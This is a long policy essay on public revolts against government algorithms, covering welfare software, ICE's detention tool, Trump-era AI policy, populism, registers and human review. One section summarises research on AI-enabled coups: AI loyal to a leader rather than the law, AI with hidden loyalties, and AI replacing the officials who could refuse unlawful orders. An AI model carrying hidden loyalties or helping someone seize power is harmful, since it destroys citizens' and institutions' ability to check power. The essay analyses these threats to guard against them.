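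President Trump rejected the push for AI regulation. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he told Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a telephone call that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax, and suggested that it served China's interests. He later said that the US would not put on the brakes. His one concession was an accord, signed on 29 September, in which AI companies promised to police themselves.

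Trump's tone changed after his party lost the midterm elections, though his main argument did not. In an interview broadcast five days after the defeat, he said that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them. But he would not accept rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). China does have rules, such as its "core socialist values" requirement for chatbots. These are not the rules American safety campaigners want, but they show that a government can restrict AI firmly and stay competitive.

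After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 19 November, Trump said that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI of every kind.

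The last remark assumes an extreme form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the winner takes everything. If that were true, almost no domestic objection could justify slowing down. But Trump was talking about who builds the most advanced AI, and it doesn't follow that the winner must use it to decide who gets help bathing at home.

By December the self-policing accord had a timetable. The White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and adopt minimum internal standards and convene board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are company commitments that voters cannot enforce. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the same meeting, says Trump still held that nobody could put the brakes on AI's development.

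On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. She did not say how she would deal with China if it kept developing advanced AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

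*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI by 24 September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the summit that week, they agreed to meet again by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that Beijing's uses "AI" where Washington's uses "SI".

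On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would check. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American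 laboratories must stay ahead.

His two positions are consistent if the competition differs from one function to another. Neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so each may be willing to restrain itself there if the other does. Each also wants better models than the other has, and those incentives look more like the prisoner's dilemma. But better models make it more tempting to let them make decisions.

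The incident channel could build some trust, but it would not provide verification, because each government would report its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, since America is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

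A government does not need other states' agreement to change how it decides benefit claims. Voters in Australia, for example, can restore assessors' discretion whether or not China agrees.

### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

Two rich countries have given up a valuable technology under public pressure while their competitors kept it.

In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, between 72 and 81 per cent of Italian voters chose to repeal three laws that supported nuclear power. The referendums did not require any plant to close, but the government shut the last reactors by 1990 and abandoned a plant under construction at Montalto di Castro. When Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94 per cent voted against it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

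Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement from the 1970s and first decided to phase out its reactors in the early 2000s. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident. Eight of the 17 reactors never ran again. About two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg's state election to take over its government, which Merkel's party had led since 1953. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off much of Germany's gas.

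The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the German decision cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the lost power. Even the higher figure was only about 0.3 per cent of Germany's national income at the time. France kept its reactors and sold electricity to its neighbours, but neither Italy nor Germany lost its place among the world's largest economies.

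Voters can impose an economic cost on their country for decades, but they don't always do so. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but Sweden still depends heavily on it. In 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law to allow new reactors.

Nuclear electricity was also only partly exposed to rivalry between states, and the public had much less success against nuclear weapons, which are directly exposed. Huge protests across western Europe in the early 1980s did not stop the US from deploying new missiles there. The US removed them after it and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy that whole class of weapon and let inspectors into each other's bases. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed.

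The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Germany could replace its nuclear power with electricity from coal plants or French reactors, whereas a government that gives up an algorithm has to find people who can make the decisions. It is also easier to check that a reactor has closed than that an agency has stopped using an algorithm, and Germany had only 17 reactors. Both countries also acted after a frightening accident that the whole public learned about at once, while automated welfare does its harm slowly and rarely causes such an event.

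Above all, the annual cost of giving up nuclear power stayed roughly constant, while the loss from giving up very capable AI might grow. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3 is about 18 per cent smaller after 20 years. Voters who tolerate a loss of 0.3 per cent may not tolerate one that large. If the warnings of permanent decline are right, a backlash against AI across the whole economy could become too costly to sustain. But there is no evidence that having people make home care decisions would slow growth by anything close to a percentage point.

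## Does taking back control give power to citizens or to leaders?

A country that can afford to have people decide home-care claims must still choose which people. The 2016 campaign to take Britain out of the European Union used the slogan "Take back control", which left open who would get it. Some control went to Parliament, and some went to ministers, who gained wide powers to rewrite former EU rules without a new act of Parliament.

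### Who could receive the power?

Suppose public anger forces a government to stop letting software decide how many hours of help an 82-year-old woman gets. Voters could forbid automated decisions on such claims in a referendum. Parliament could write the criteria into law and check how the department applies them. Courts could annul any decision given without reasons. The assessor who visits her could set the hours. Or the prime minister could tell the department what the software should do.

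All of these would count as taking back control, but they would leave her in very different positions. An assessor can take account of a new symptom the same afternoon, but may be inconsistent or prejudiced. A court can protect her even if most voters would rather spend the money elsewhere, but only after somebody sues. A referendum lets voters decide the rule, but gives nobody a say over her case. A prime minister can improve or worsen her position within days.

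The people who stop a system often don't gain authority from it. English pupils, for example, forced the withdrawal of A-level grades set by a formula, but their teachers' judgements replaced it. The table shows who stopped the system and who gained authority in earlier cases.

| Case | Main recipient of the power | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Front-line professionals | Teachers' grades replaced most of the formula's |
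| Robodebt | Courts | A test case made the government concede that averaging could not prove a debt |
| Arkansas home care | Courts, then the department | A judge barred the formula, but officials chose its replacement |
| Michigan's fraud software | Legislature and front-line staff | A new law required staff to assess fraud |
| Police facial recognition | Legislatures | City councils banned it |
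| Data-centre measures | Voters directly | Voters set limits on buildings, not on government software |
| Texas permits | Head of government | The governor stopped the permits and later let them resume |
| US veterans' contracts | Head of government | The president's team used AI to press staff to cancel contracts |

In each of these cases, voters pressured someone else, who then decided what to do about a government algorithm. The voters gained no authority over it themselves. Representative government normally works this way, and it is not alarming when a city council makes the decision. It matters more when the anger benefits a head of government who already commands the department that runs the software.

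### Why a leader might keep the system

A candidate who campaigns against a secret algorithm has good reasons to keep it after winning. Scrapping it could mean hiring hundreds of caseworkers and waiting years for them to learn the job, but the winner can change a number in the algorithm in an afternoon.

In the hypothetical points formula for home care, a woman with 20 points fell just short of the 22 needed for Level 4. If the new prime minister lowers the threshold to 20, she gets her extra hours, and the government has kept its promise without hiring anyone. But the prime minister could also raise the threshold again the next year, or add two points for applicants in marginal districts. The letters to applicants wouldn't show either change, because they give only the level.

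Human administration limits how much control a president has over the government. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalls from his time as a lawyer in the US justice department's national security division that decisions were scattered, information stayed in separate offices, and civil servants had enormous autonomy, mainly because nobody can supervise millions of employees. AI could act as what he calls a "cognitive proxy", applying the president's preferences to decisions in every agency. In a response, DiNapoli (2026) highlights Rozenshtein's claim that the real limit on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". If that is right, a technology that removes the practical limit would greatly expand presidential power, even without a change to the constitution.

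Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, could do this. That may be true for simple instructions, such as flagging every expired visa. It is harder to believe for decisions that need judgement, given how badly the tool for veterans' contracts performed, although it used old models.

American voters who wanted a smaller bureaucracy already have a more automated one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI as of 13 April 2026, including 1,818 that were deployed or in pilot. The count does not measure how much authority any of these programs has.

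### How an American agency changed its tool

The US government, for example, kept a system used in immigration enforcement and changed its instructions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people for alleged immigration offences and decides whether to detain them until their cases are heard. Since 2013, its officers have made that decision with help from a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which uses factors such as family ties, time in the country and criminal history.

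Until 2017 the program could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June that year, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, ICE removed release from the possible recommendations. Donald Trump had taken office less than five months earlier, after promising tougher immigration enforcement. Officers still entered details of people's families and criminal records, but nothing they entered could lead the program to recommend release. The Intercept (2020) reports that the option of release on bond had already disappeared in 2015, under Barack Obama.

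An officer could in principle disagree with the program, and a supervisor decided the cases the program referred. The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* alleges that this made almost no difference in New York, because officers treated a recommendation to detain as binding and supervisors almost always ordered detention too.

Outsiders struggled to find this out. Reuters reported the change in 2018. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested the New York office's records but had to sue to get them, as its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* recounts. The NYCLU's figures showed that the office had released about 47 per cent of people rated low-risk before the change and about 3 per cent afterwards. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to publish the program's method, about seven years after officers across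 the country began using it.

A federal judge ordered the New York office to restore individual assessments in 2020, nearly three years after the change. ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* reports that the office had to complete each assessment within 48 hours of an arrest. The two sides settled in March 2022, and PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders Secure Settlement with ICE to End Its Secret Practice* (2022) reports that the agreement secures a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrests. The judge could act because federal law already required officers to consider each person individually.

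The case shows how little a new administration may need to change. The computers, the forms and most of the officers stayed, but one missing option helped turn a tool for sorting people into one that favoured detention for everybody. It is not an example of a revolt that went wrong, because nobody had voted against the program and few voters can have heard of it.

### Orders that people can refuse

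ICE's human officers did not prevent the change, though officials can at least leak or refuse an unlawful order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds two legal reasons why American officials might resist. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey. By default, AI systems would have neither reason.

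Numbers matter too. Suppose an unlawful instruction needs the cooperation of 1,000 caseworkers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If ten people who maintain the software are enough, the chance of secrecy is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. In reality caseworkers watch one another, and fear can keep a whole office quiet, so the first figure greatly exaggerates how safe the public is. Robodebt involved a large department, and some of its officials misled the Ombudsman about it. Still, a leader who needs fewer people has fewer people to worry about.

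Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this argument to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI much more capable than today's could replace the soldiers and officials whose help people have always needed to seize power illegally. The paper identifies three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader rather than its rules, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and advanced capabilities that only a few people can use.

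The first danger is the most relevant to populism, because an elected leader could create it openly. A government might order officials and their AI systems to follow the leader's instructions in the name of efficiency or the people's will, and no single change would have to look like a coup. If courts or parliament later objected, the leader might no longer need the officials who would once have obeyed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to require AI systems that obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, to have outsiders inspect these systems for hidden loyalties, and to share access to them among several institutions.

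Their argument depends on AI being able to do the work of soldiers and senior officials, and on leaders controlling it reliably. A program that calculates home-care hours cannot help anyone seize a country, but it can get a government used to having nobody below the minister with the power to say no.

But officials can use that power to obstruct a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one, and a prime minister who has won an election on a promise of more home care is entitled to have the department deliver it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obedient AI could make government more responsive to voters, but they worry that the same obedience would serve a president who ignored the law. A rule that protects refusal only when an order is unlawful would get most of the benefit, but someone other than the person giving the order would have to decide whether it is lawful.

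### What populists have done in office

How much to worry depends partly on how leaders who claim to act for the people usually treat the institutions that could stop them. The broadest evidence comes from *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023). It covers almost 1,500 leaders of 60 countries, which together produce more than 95 per cent of the world's output, and identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020.

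The study identified populist leaders by their anti-elite rhetoric and their claim to represent the people, and searched 770 books, chapters and articles to apply these criteria consistently. It did not use leaders' policies or treatment of the courts as criteria, since that would have meant assuming part of its conclusion.

Comparing populist-run countries with all others would be unfair, because populists often take over after a crisis. In the five years before a populist took office, 37.5 per cent of the countries had a banking crisis, compared with 20.3 per cent of the possible comparison countries. Funke and colleagues therefore built an artificial double for each country, a weighted mixture of other countries (perhaps 60 per cent one and 40 per cent another) that had followed nearly the same economic path for the 15 years before the populist took office. If the double's income per person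 then grew from 100 to 140 while the real country's grew only to 126, populist rule would appear to have cost the country 10 per cent of its income.

On average the gap was 10 per cent after 15 years, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. When Funke and colleagues pretended that populists had come to power in countries where they had not, the gap was only a quarter to a third as large. Inequality did not fall noticeably, so the loss does not seem to have come with a fairer distribution.

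They applied the same method to ratings of how far courts constrain the government, how fair elections are and how free the media are. All three fell relative to the doubles, starting shortly after populists took office. Ten years later the gap was between 5 and 15 points, depending on the measure and sample. Funke and colleagues compare this gap to the difference between Norway and Colombia. Populists also stayed in power for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders, and few left in the ordinary way, such as by losing an election.

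When an elected leader weakens courts, officials and legislatures, political scientists call it executive aggrandisement. Familiar cases are Hungary under Viktor Orbán after 2010 and Poland under the Law and Justice party from 2015 to 2023. Executive aggrandisement usually stops short of dictatorship. Only 8 of the 51 populists became fully authoritarian, and most of those 8 ruled decades ago.

The economic result is less certain than the institutional one. Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, reproduced a simpler set of the study's growth estimates and then added the years 1915 to 1945, which the study had left out. The estimated loss over five years fell from 0.97 to 0.43 percentage points of growth a year, and the loss over 15 years fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Neither new estimate was statistically significant. The results barely changed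 when they altered how they dated populist governments. They did not retest the comparison with artificial doubles, so the 10 per cent figure still stands, but it deserves less confidence than its precision suggests.

Comparisons with doubles also cannot rule out every other explanation. Voters may turn to a populist because they see trouble coming that past economic figures don't show. None of these leaders took over a state in which AI made most of the decisions. The evidence gives a reason to expect that a populist who inherited such a state would try to weaken the courts, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much easier AI would make this.

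### The case for populist correction

Averages for populists in government leave out much of what populist movements achieve. In 1892 the American People's Party, whose members called themselves Populists, demanded a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators. The party never won the presidency and soon collapsed, but constitutional amendments secured both demands in 1913. Other reformers deserve much of the credit, but the Populists helped put indebted farmers' neglected complaints on the national agenda.

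Populist campaigns can also bring people to the polls. Nearly 3 million more people voted in Britain's 2016 referendum than in the general election the year before. The wider evidence is mixed. Arndt Leininger and Maurits Meijers (2021), in *Do Populist Parties Increase Voter Turnout?*, studied 315 elections in 31 European democracies. They found higher turnout in eastern Europe when populist parties already had seats in parliament, but no such effect in western Europe.

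Bolivia's Evo Morales illustrates both sides of the argument. In 2006 he became the first Indigenous president of a country that had long given its Indigenous majority little say in government. Funke and colleagues count him among the very few populists whose countries had sustained growth, but also among the leaders who rewrote constitutions and weakened the checks on their own power. In 2016 Bolivians voted narrowly against letting him run for a fourth term, but the following year the constitutional court ruled that he could.

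Popular pressure can improve a state even if the movement behind it never governs. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that industrial workers' power to mobilise led democracies to adopt social security and formal collective bargaining in the early twentieth century, which offset the rise of populist socialist movements. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a society stays free only while the state and the public are both strong enough to restrain each other. On that view, occasional revolts help keep a country in the corridor. Highly capable AI could push it out by giving the state overwhelming means of surveillance or private groups enough power to ignore the state.

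Legitimacy is also a strong argument for leaving these decisions to elected leaders. Somebody has to decide whether a daughter's Sunday visits reduce her mother's home care. Voters can at least dismiss a minister who makes that choice, but they cannot dismiss a contractor's analyst and may never learn that there was a choice. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), an opinion article by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that handing decisions to unelected experts has already fed populism by making people feel they had lost control. He thinks AI could deepen that feeling, because the companies that own the main models increasingly set rules that public institutions used to set.

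This is a persuasive argument for letting elected people choose the criteria, but a much less persuasive one for letting them apply those criteria without limits. A government with a majority may legitimately raise the threshold for everyone from 22 points to 24. Its majority does not entitle it to refuse care to a particular critic, or to hide the new threshold from the voters who are supposed to judge it. Judges and auditors are unelected too, but their job is to check whether the government followed the rule, not to choose it.

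Fortunato also doubts that populists would reliably oppose the AI companies. He argues that both groups tend to see courts and regulators as obstacles to speed and control, so a populist government that weakens regulators may end up helping the firms its supporters dislike. This is plausible, but Steve Bannon's defence of state AI laws suggests it is not inevitable.

### What separates the outcomes?

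Suppose two prime ministers win on the same promise to control the algorithm that scores applicants for home care. Both keep the software and quietly add two points to the scores of applicants in marginal districts. Only the first country requires the department to publish every change to the formula, lets a parliamentary committee run test cases through the live system, and has judges who can annul the results and whom the prime minister cannot remove.

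In the first country, a journalist or a rival candidate could spot the extra points within days. The committee matters because a ministry might publish one formula and run another, which only someone with access to the system could detect. The court matters because the governing party may have a majority on the committee and strong reasons not to act. In the second country, people would have to notice that pensioners in some towns were doing unusually well, and then prove why.

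Existing systems fit this fairly well. ICE's program had no public instructions, which helps explain why it took nearly three years for a court to order a remedy. Two US senators could not get an accurate list of the cancelled veterans' contracts, so Congress could not readily check what the AI had contributed. Bolivia had a constitutional court throughout, but the court did not protect the result of the 2016 referendum.

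Of these safeguards, independent courts are probably the hardest to do without. Published instructions would have revealed ICE's change sooner, but the agency might have defended it, and many of Trump's voters would have approved. The detainees were not citizens and could not vote. The judge gave them an individual decision that the law already promised them, which even complete control by the voters would not have done. But a court needs evidence, and in this case it came from a records request and a lawsuit to enforce that request.

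Very capable AI would put courts under more strain. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an automated administration might act on a whole population before a judge could hear the first case, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which took Robodebt's victims years. They also ask whether government AI could be designed to obey court orders automatically and to report to Congress. If it could, a leader might be easier to restrain than one who relies on human officials, who may hesitate when a minister and a judge give conflicting orders. But whoever controlled the software would have to accept that design and keep it after losing a case.

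## Which arrangements would make public anger an effective check?

A leader who already controls an obedient system has little reason to accept new limits on it. Safeguards are easier to pass before a scandal, or soon after one, while politicians are still apologising. Australia had a chance to pass them in 2023, when the Robodebt royal commission reported, but it still has no general law on automated decisions.

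Safeguards can help people trace a harm to software, stop the software and replace it.

### Public registers

A public register lets outsiders see which algorithms a government uses and what for. The Dutch register is one of the fullest. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions in early June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. But about 43 per cent of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing, and only 41 descriptions were labelled high-risk AI.

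Readers cannot tell from a register's total how many systems are missing. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch register listed only 5 per cent of government AI systems, based on 433 systems reported to it by 70 organisations (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*). The figure exaggerates the neglect, because 167 of the systems were still experimental and the rules did not require every system to be listed. The Dutch data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory for government bodies (Privacy Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*).

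Government departments and many public-facing agencies in Britain must use a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by that March, meeting their target. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later found 136 from 73 public bodies.

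The departments met the target by working through a list they had drawn up themselves. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to parliament, said that no central count covers every AI tool in use, so nobody can say what share of them the records represent. The duty to publish records is a policy, not a law, and the government enforces it partly by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they receive money for a tool. Public bodies may withhold information that could hamper the police or help people game a system (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*). This exception is significant because about half of the 61 cancelled systems that Joanna Redden's team found concerned policing and the law.

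Both registers have worked for publishing information, but successful campaigns that began with an entry in either are much harder to find.

### Telling the person affected

Few applicants for home care will open a register, so they need to hear about the software some other way. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published a policy on how they did it.

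From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose when a program makes, or substantially informs, decisions that significantly affect people (Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026)). The duty is broad, but organisations can meet it in their general privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. Quebec requires public bodies to notify the individual and, on request, to give the main reasons for the decision and access to a person who can review it. But the Quebec rule applies only to decisions made exclusively by automated means (Blakes 2026), so a department that had an official sign every letter could argue that its decisions fell outside it. A better law would combine Australia's broad scope with Quebec's individual notice.

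The explanation also has to be usable. In the hypothetical points formula, the most helpful fact the letter could include is that the woman would have got Level 4 without her daughter's Sunday visits. The European Union's top court suggested something similar in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that handing over a complex formula was not enough, and that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The stakes can be high, since one level of Australian home care is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

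### What the EU has postponed

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most ambitious rules. It classes many AI systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess how it could affect people's rights. They must also assign competent people to oversee it and tell those affected. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements.

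Most of this has not been tested. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). The rights assessments were due to move with them, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*, which was published before the amendment passed. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use until the rules defining them apply. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

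Even then, the act will cover only AI. It excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt.

### Why a reviewer may approve everything

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the promise of it can make governments more willing to adopt faulty algorithms.

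In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Officials could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that some officials lacked time, some feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and some assumed that the program was objective.

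Software can also remove a decision that an official is supposed to make. From 2022, Australian law let officials decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment, but the government's IT system cancelled it as soon as they recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. The Ombudsman found that officials never considered whether to cancel the payment, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

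A reviewer may also have a sensible reason to approve everything. Suppose a program gets 95 of every 100 cases right. If the reviewer approves them all, 5 will be wrong. If she instead catches half of the program's errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions, the number of errors will be

5 × 0.5 + 95 × 0.05 = 7.25.

Her extra effort has made the results worse. To improve on the program, she needs information it lacks, such as what she saw in the applicant's kitchen.

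Reviewers sometimes have the information they need to correct a program's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when a fault had produced the wrong score. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that the program alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that staff reduced the gap to 9 per cent.

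Experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, published in 2023, also suggest that people do not inevitably defer to algorithms. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, but 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, public anger may improve human review for a while, even when the system stays in place.

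A law can at least define what counts as review. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that California's rules for businesses require a reviewer to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An Australian home-care assessor would not qualify, because assessors lack that authority. A regulator could also check how often reviewers disagree with the software and how long they spend on each case. A very low rate of disagreement could mean that reviewers were rubber-stamping decisions or that the software was excellent, so the regulator would have reason to test the reviewers with cases that contained known errors.

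### Laws that allow more automation

Some governments have been loosening their rules on automated decisions. British data protection law used to allow significant decisions made entirely by software only if a contract required them, another law authorised them or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows them much more widely, except where they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records (Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026)). People can still object, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

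The change probably matters more to companies than to ministries, because parliament could already authorise a ministry to automate. But it moves the burden from the organisation, which had to justify automating a decision, to the individual, who has to ask for human review. The bill also gave ministers power to define when human involvement is "meaningful". A member of the House of Lords warned in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that a government could use this power to waive restrictions when human review got in the way of performance.

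In Australia, a 2026 bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government accepted both recommendations and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it asked the attorney-general to lead development of a framework.

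Meanwhile the health department introduced its home-care algorithm. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had complied with neither recommendation. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney had introduced a bill that would implement both recommendations and require human override for high-risk decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)).

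The rule on automated decisions is clearer than it was before Robodebt. Guidance for the officials who instruct legislative drafters says that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision (OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026)). A future minister would then have to ask parliament openly for that authority. But the Attorney-General's Department had already found 46 laws that grant it, some without safeguards (Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*).

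### Stopping a system

Collective lawsuits have the best record. They secured Robodebt's refunds, and they can stop a system before anyone proves an individual loss. In 2018 several Dutch civil-liberties organisations, joined by a trade union, sued over SyRI, a program that combined government data to flag possible welfare and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the program worked. The government did not appeal. The case took almost two years, even though the claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

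A power to suspend a system could work faster. When Australia's employment department discovered that its system was cancelling payments unlawfully, its secretary paused the cancellations without waiting for a court. But almost ten months passed between the first legal warning, in September 2023, and the pause. An outside body with the power to order a temporary halt might have acted sooner, because it would not have had to admit a mistake of its own.

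In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the employment service to stop using an algorithm that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work. A court overturned the order that December, and the litigation continued for years. So a regulator can temporarily halt a government algorithm without settling whether it is lawful.

With an expiry date, an algorithm would stop unless parliament voted to renew it, so its opponents would not need a majority to end it. In France, a 2023 law allowed software that detects suspicious events in video footage to be used at the Paris Olympics and other large events until March 2025. The government sought two more years through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. Ministers tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

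The French expiry date forced the government to defend the software in public, which is useful even if parliament renews it. But renewals can become routine. The US Congress renewed a major surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. And if nobody could do a benefits algorithm's work the morning after it expired, parliament would have to renew it, so the expiry date would put little pressure on the government.

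### Keeping people able to decide

A ministry can make that threat credible by keeping some caseworkers who still decide cases themselves. How many it needs depends on how quickly it wants to recover. The table uses the earlier example of an office with 1,000 caseworkers, each of whom can train two recruits in two years, and adds an illustrative cost of £50,000 a year for each person kept.

| Experienced caseworkers kept | Time to rebuild the office | Annual cost |
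|---|---|---|
| 334 | 2 years | £16.7 million |
| 112 | 4 years | £5.6 million |
| 38 | 6 years | £1.9 million |

Keeping a third of the staff would cancel a large part of the savings from automation. But those staff could handle appeals and the hardest cases, and decide a random sample of ordinary ones without seeing the software's answer. The sample would keep their skills in use and let the ministry see where they disagreed with the software. It should include easy cases too, because recruits learn from them.

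A government can replace an algorithm's decisions quickly if it already has a record of human judgments. England was able to replace its A-level results within days because teachers had already submitted grades. If Australian assessors had to write down the funding level they would choose before they saw the algorithm's, the department could use their answers as a temporary substitute. It would also know how often the two differed, which it can't learn by counting appeals. This would take only a few minutes per case, though assessors who wanted to avoid awkward questions might start writing down what they expected the algorithm to choose.

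Rehearsing manual decisions would reveal details missing from the records, such as who has the forms and whether the payment system accepts a decision typed in by hand. Governments have mostly learned such details in emergencies. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service, and hospitals had to cancel appointments and work on paper. Full recovery took about four months. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after a break of more than 15 years, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Agencies that handle benefit claims plan for computer failures, but there is little public evidence that any regularly practise deciding claims without their algorithms.

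### Who should be able to stop the software?

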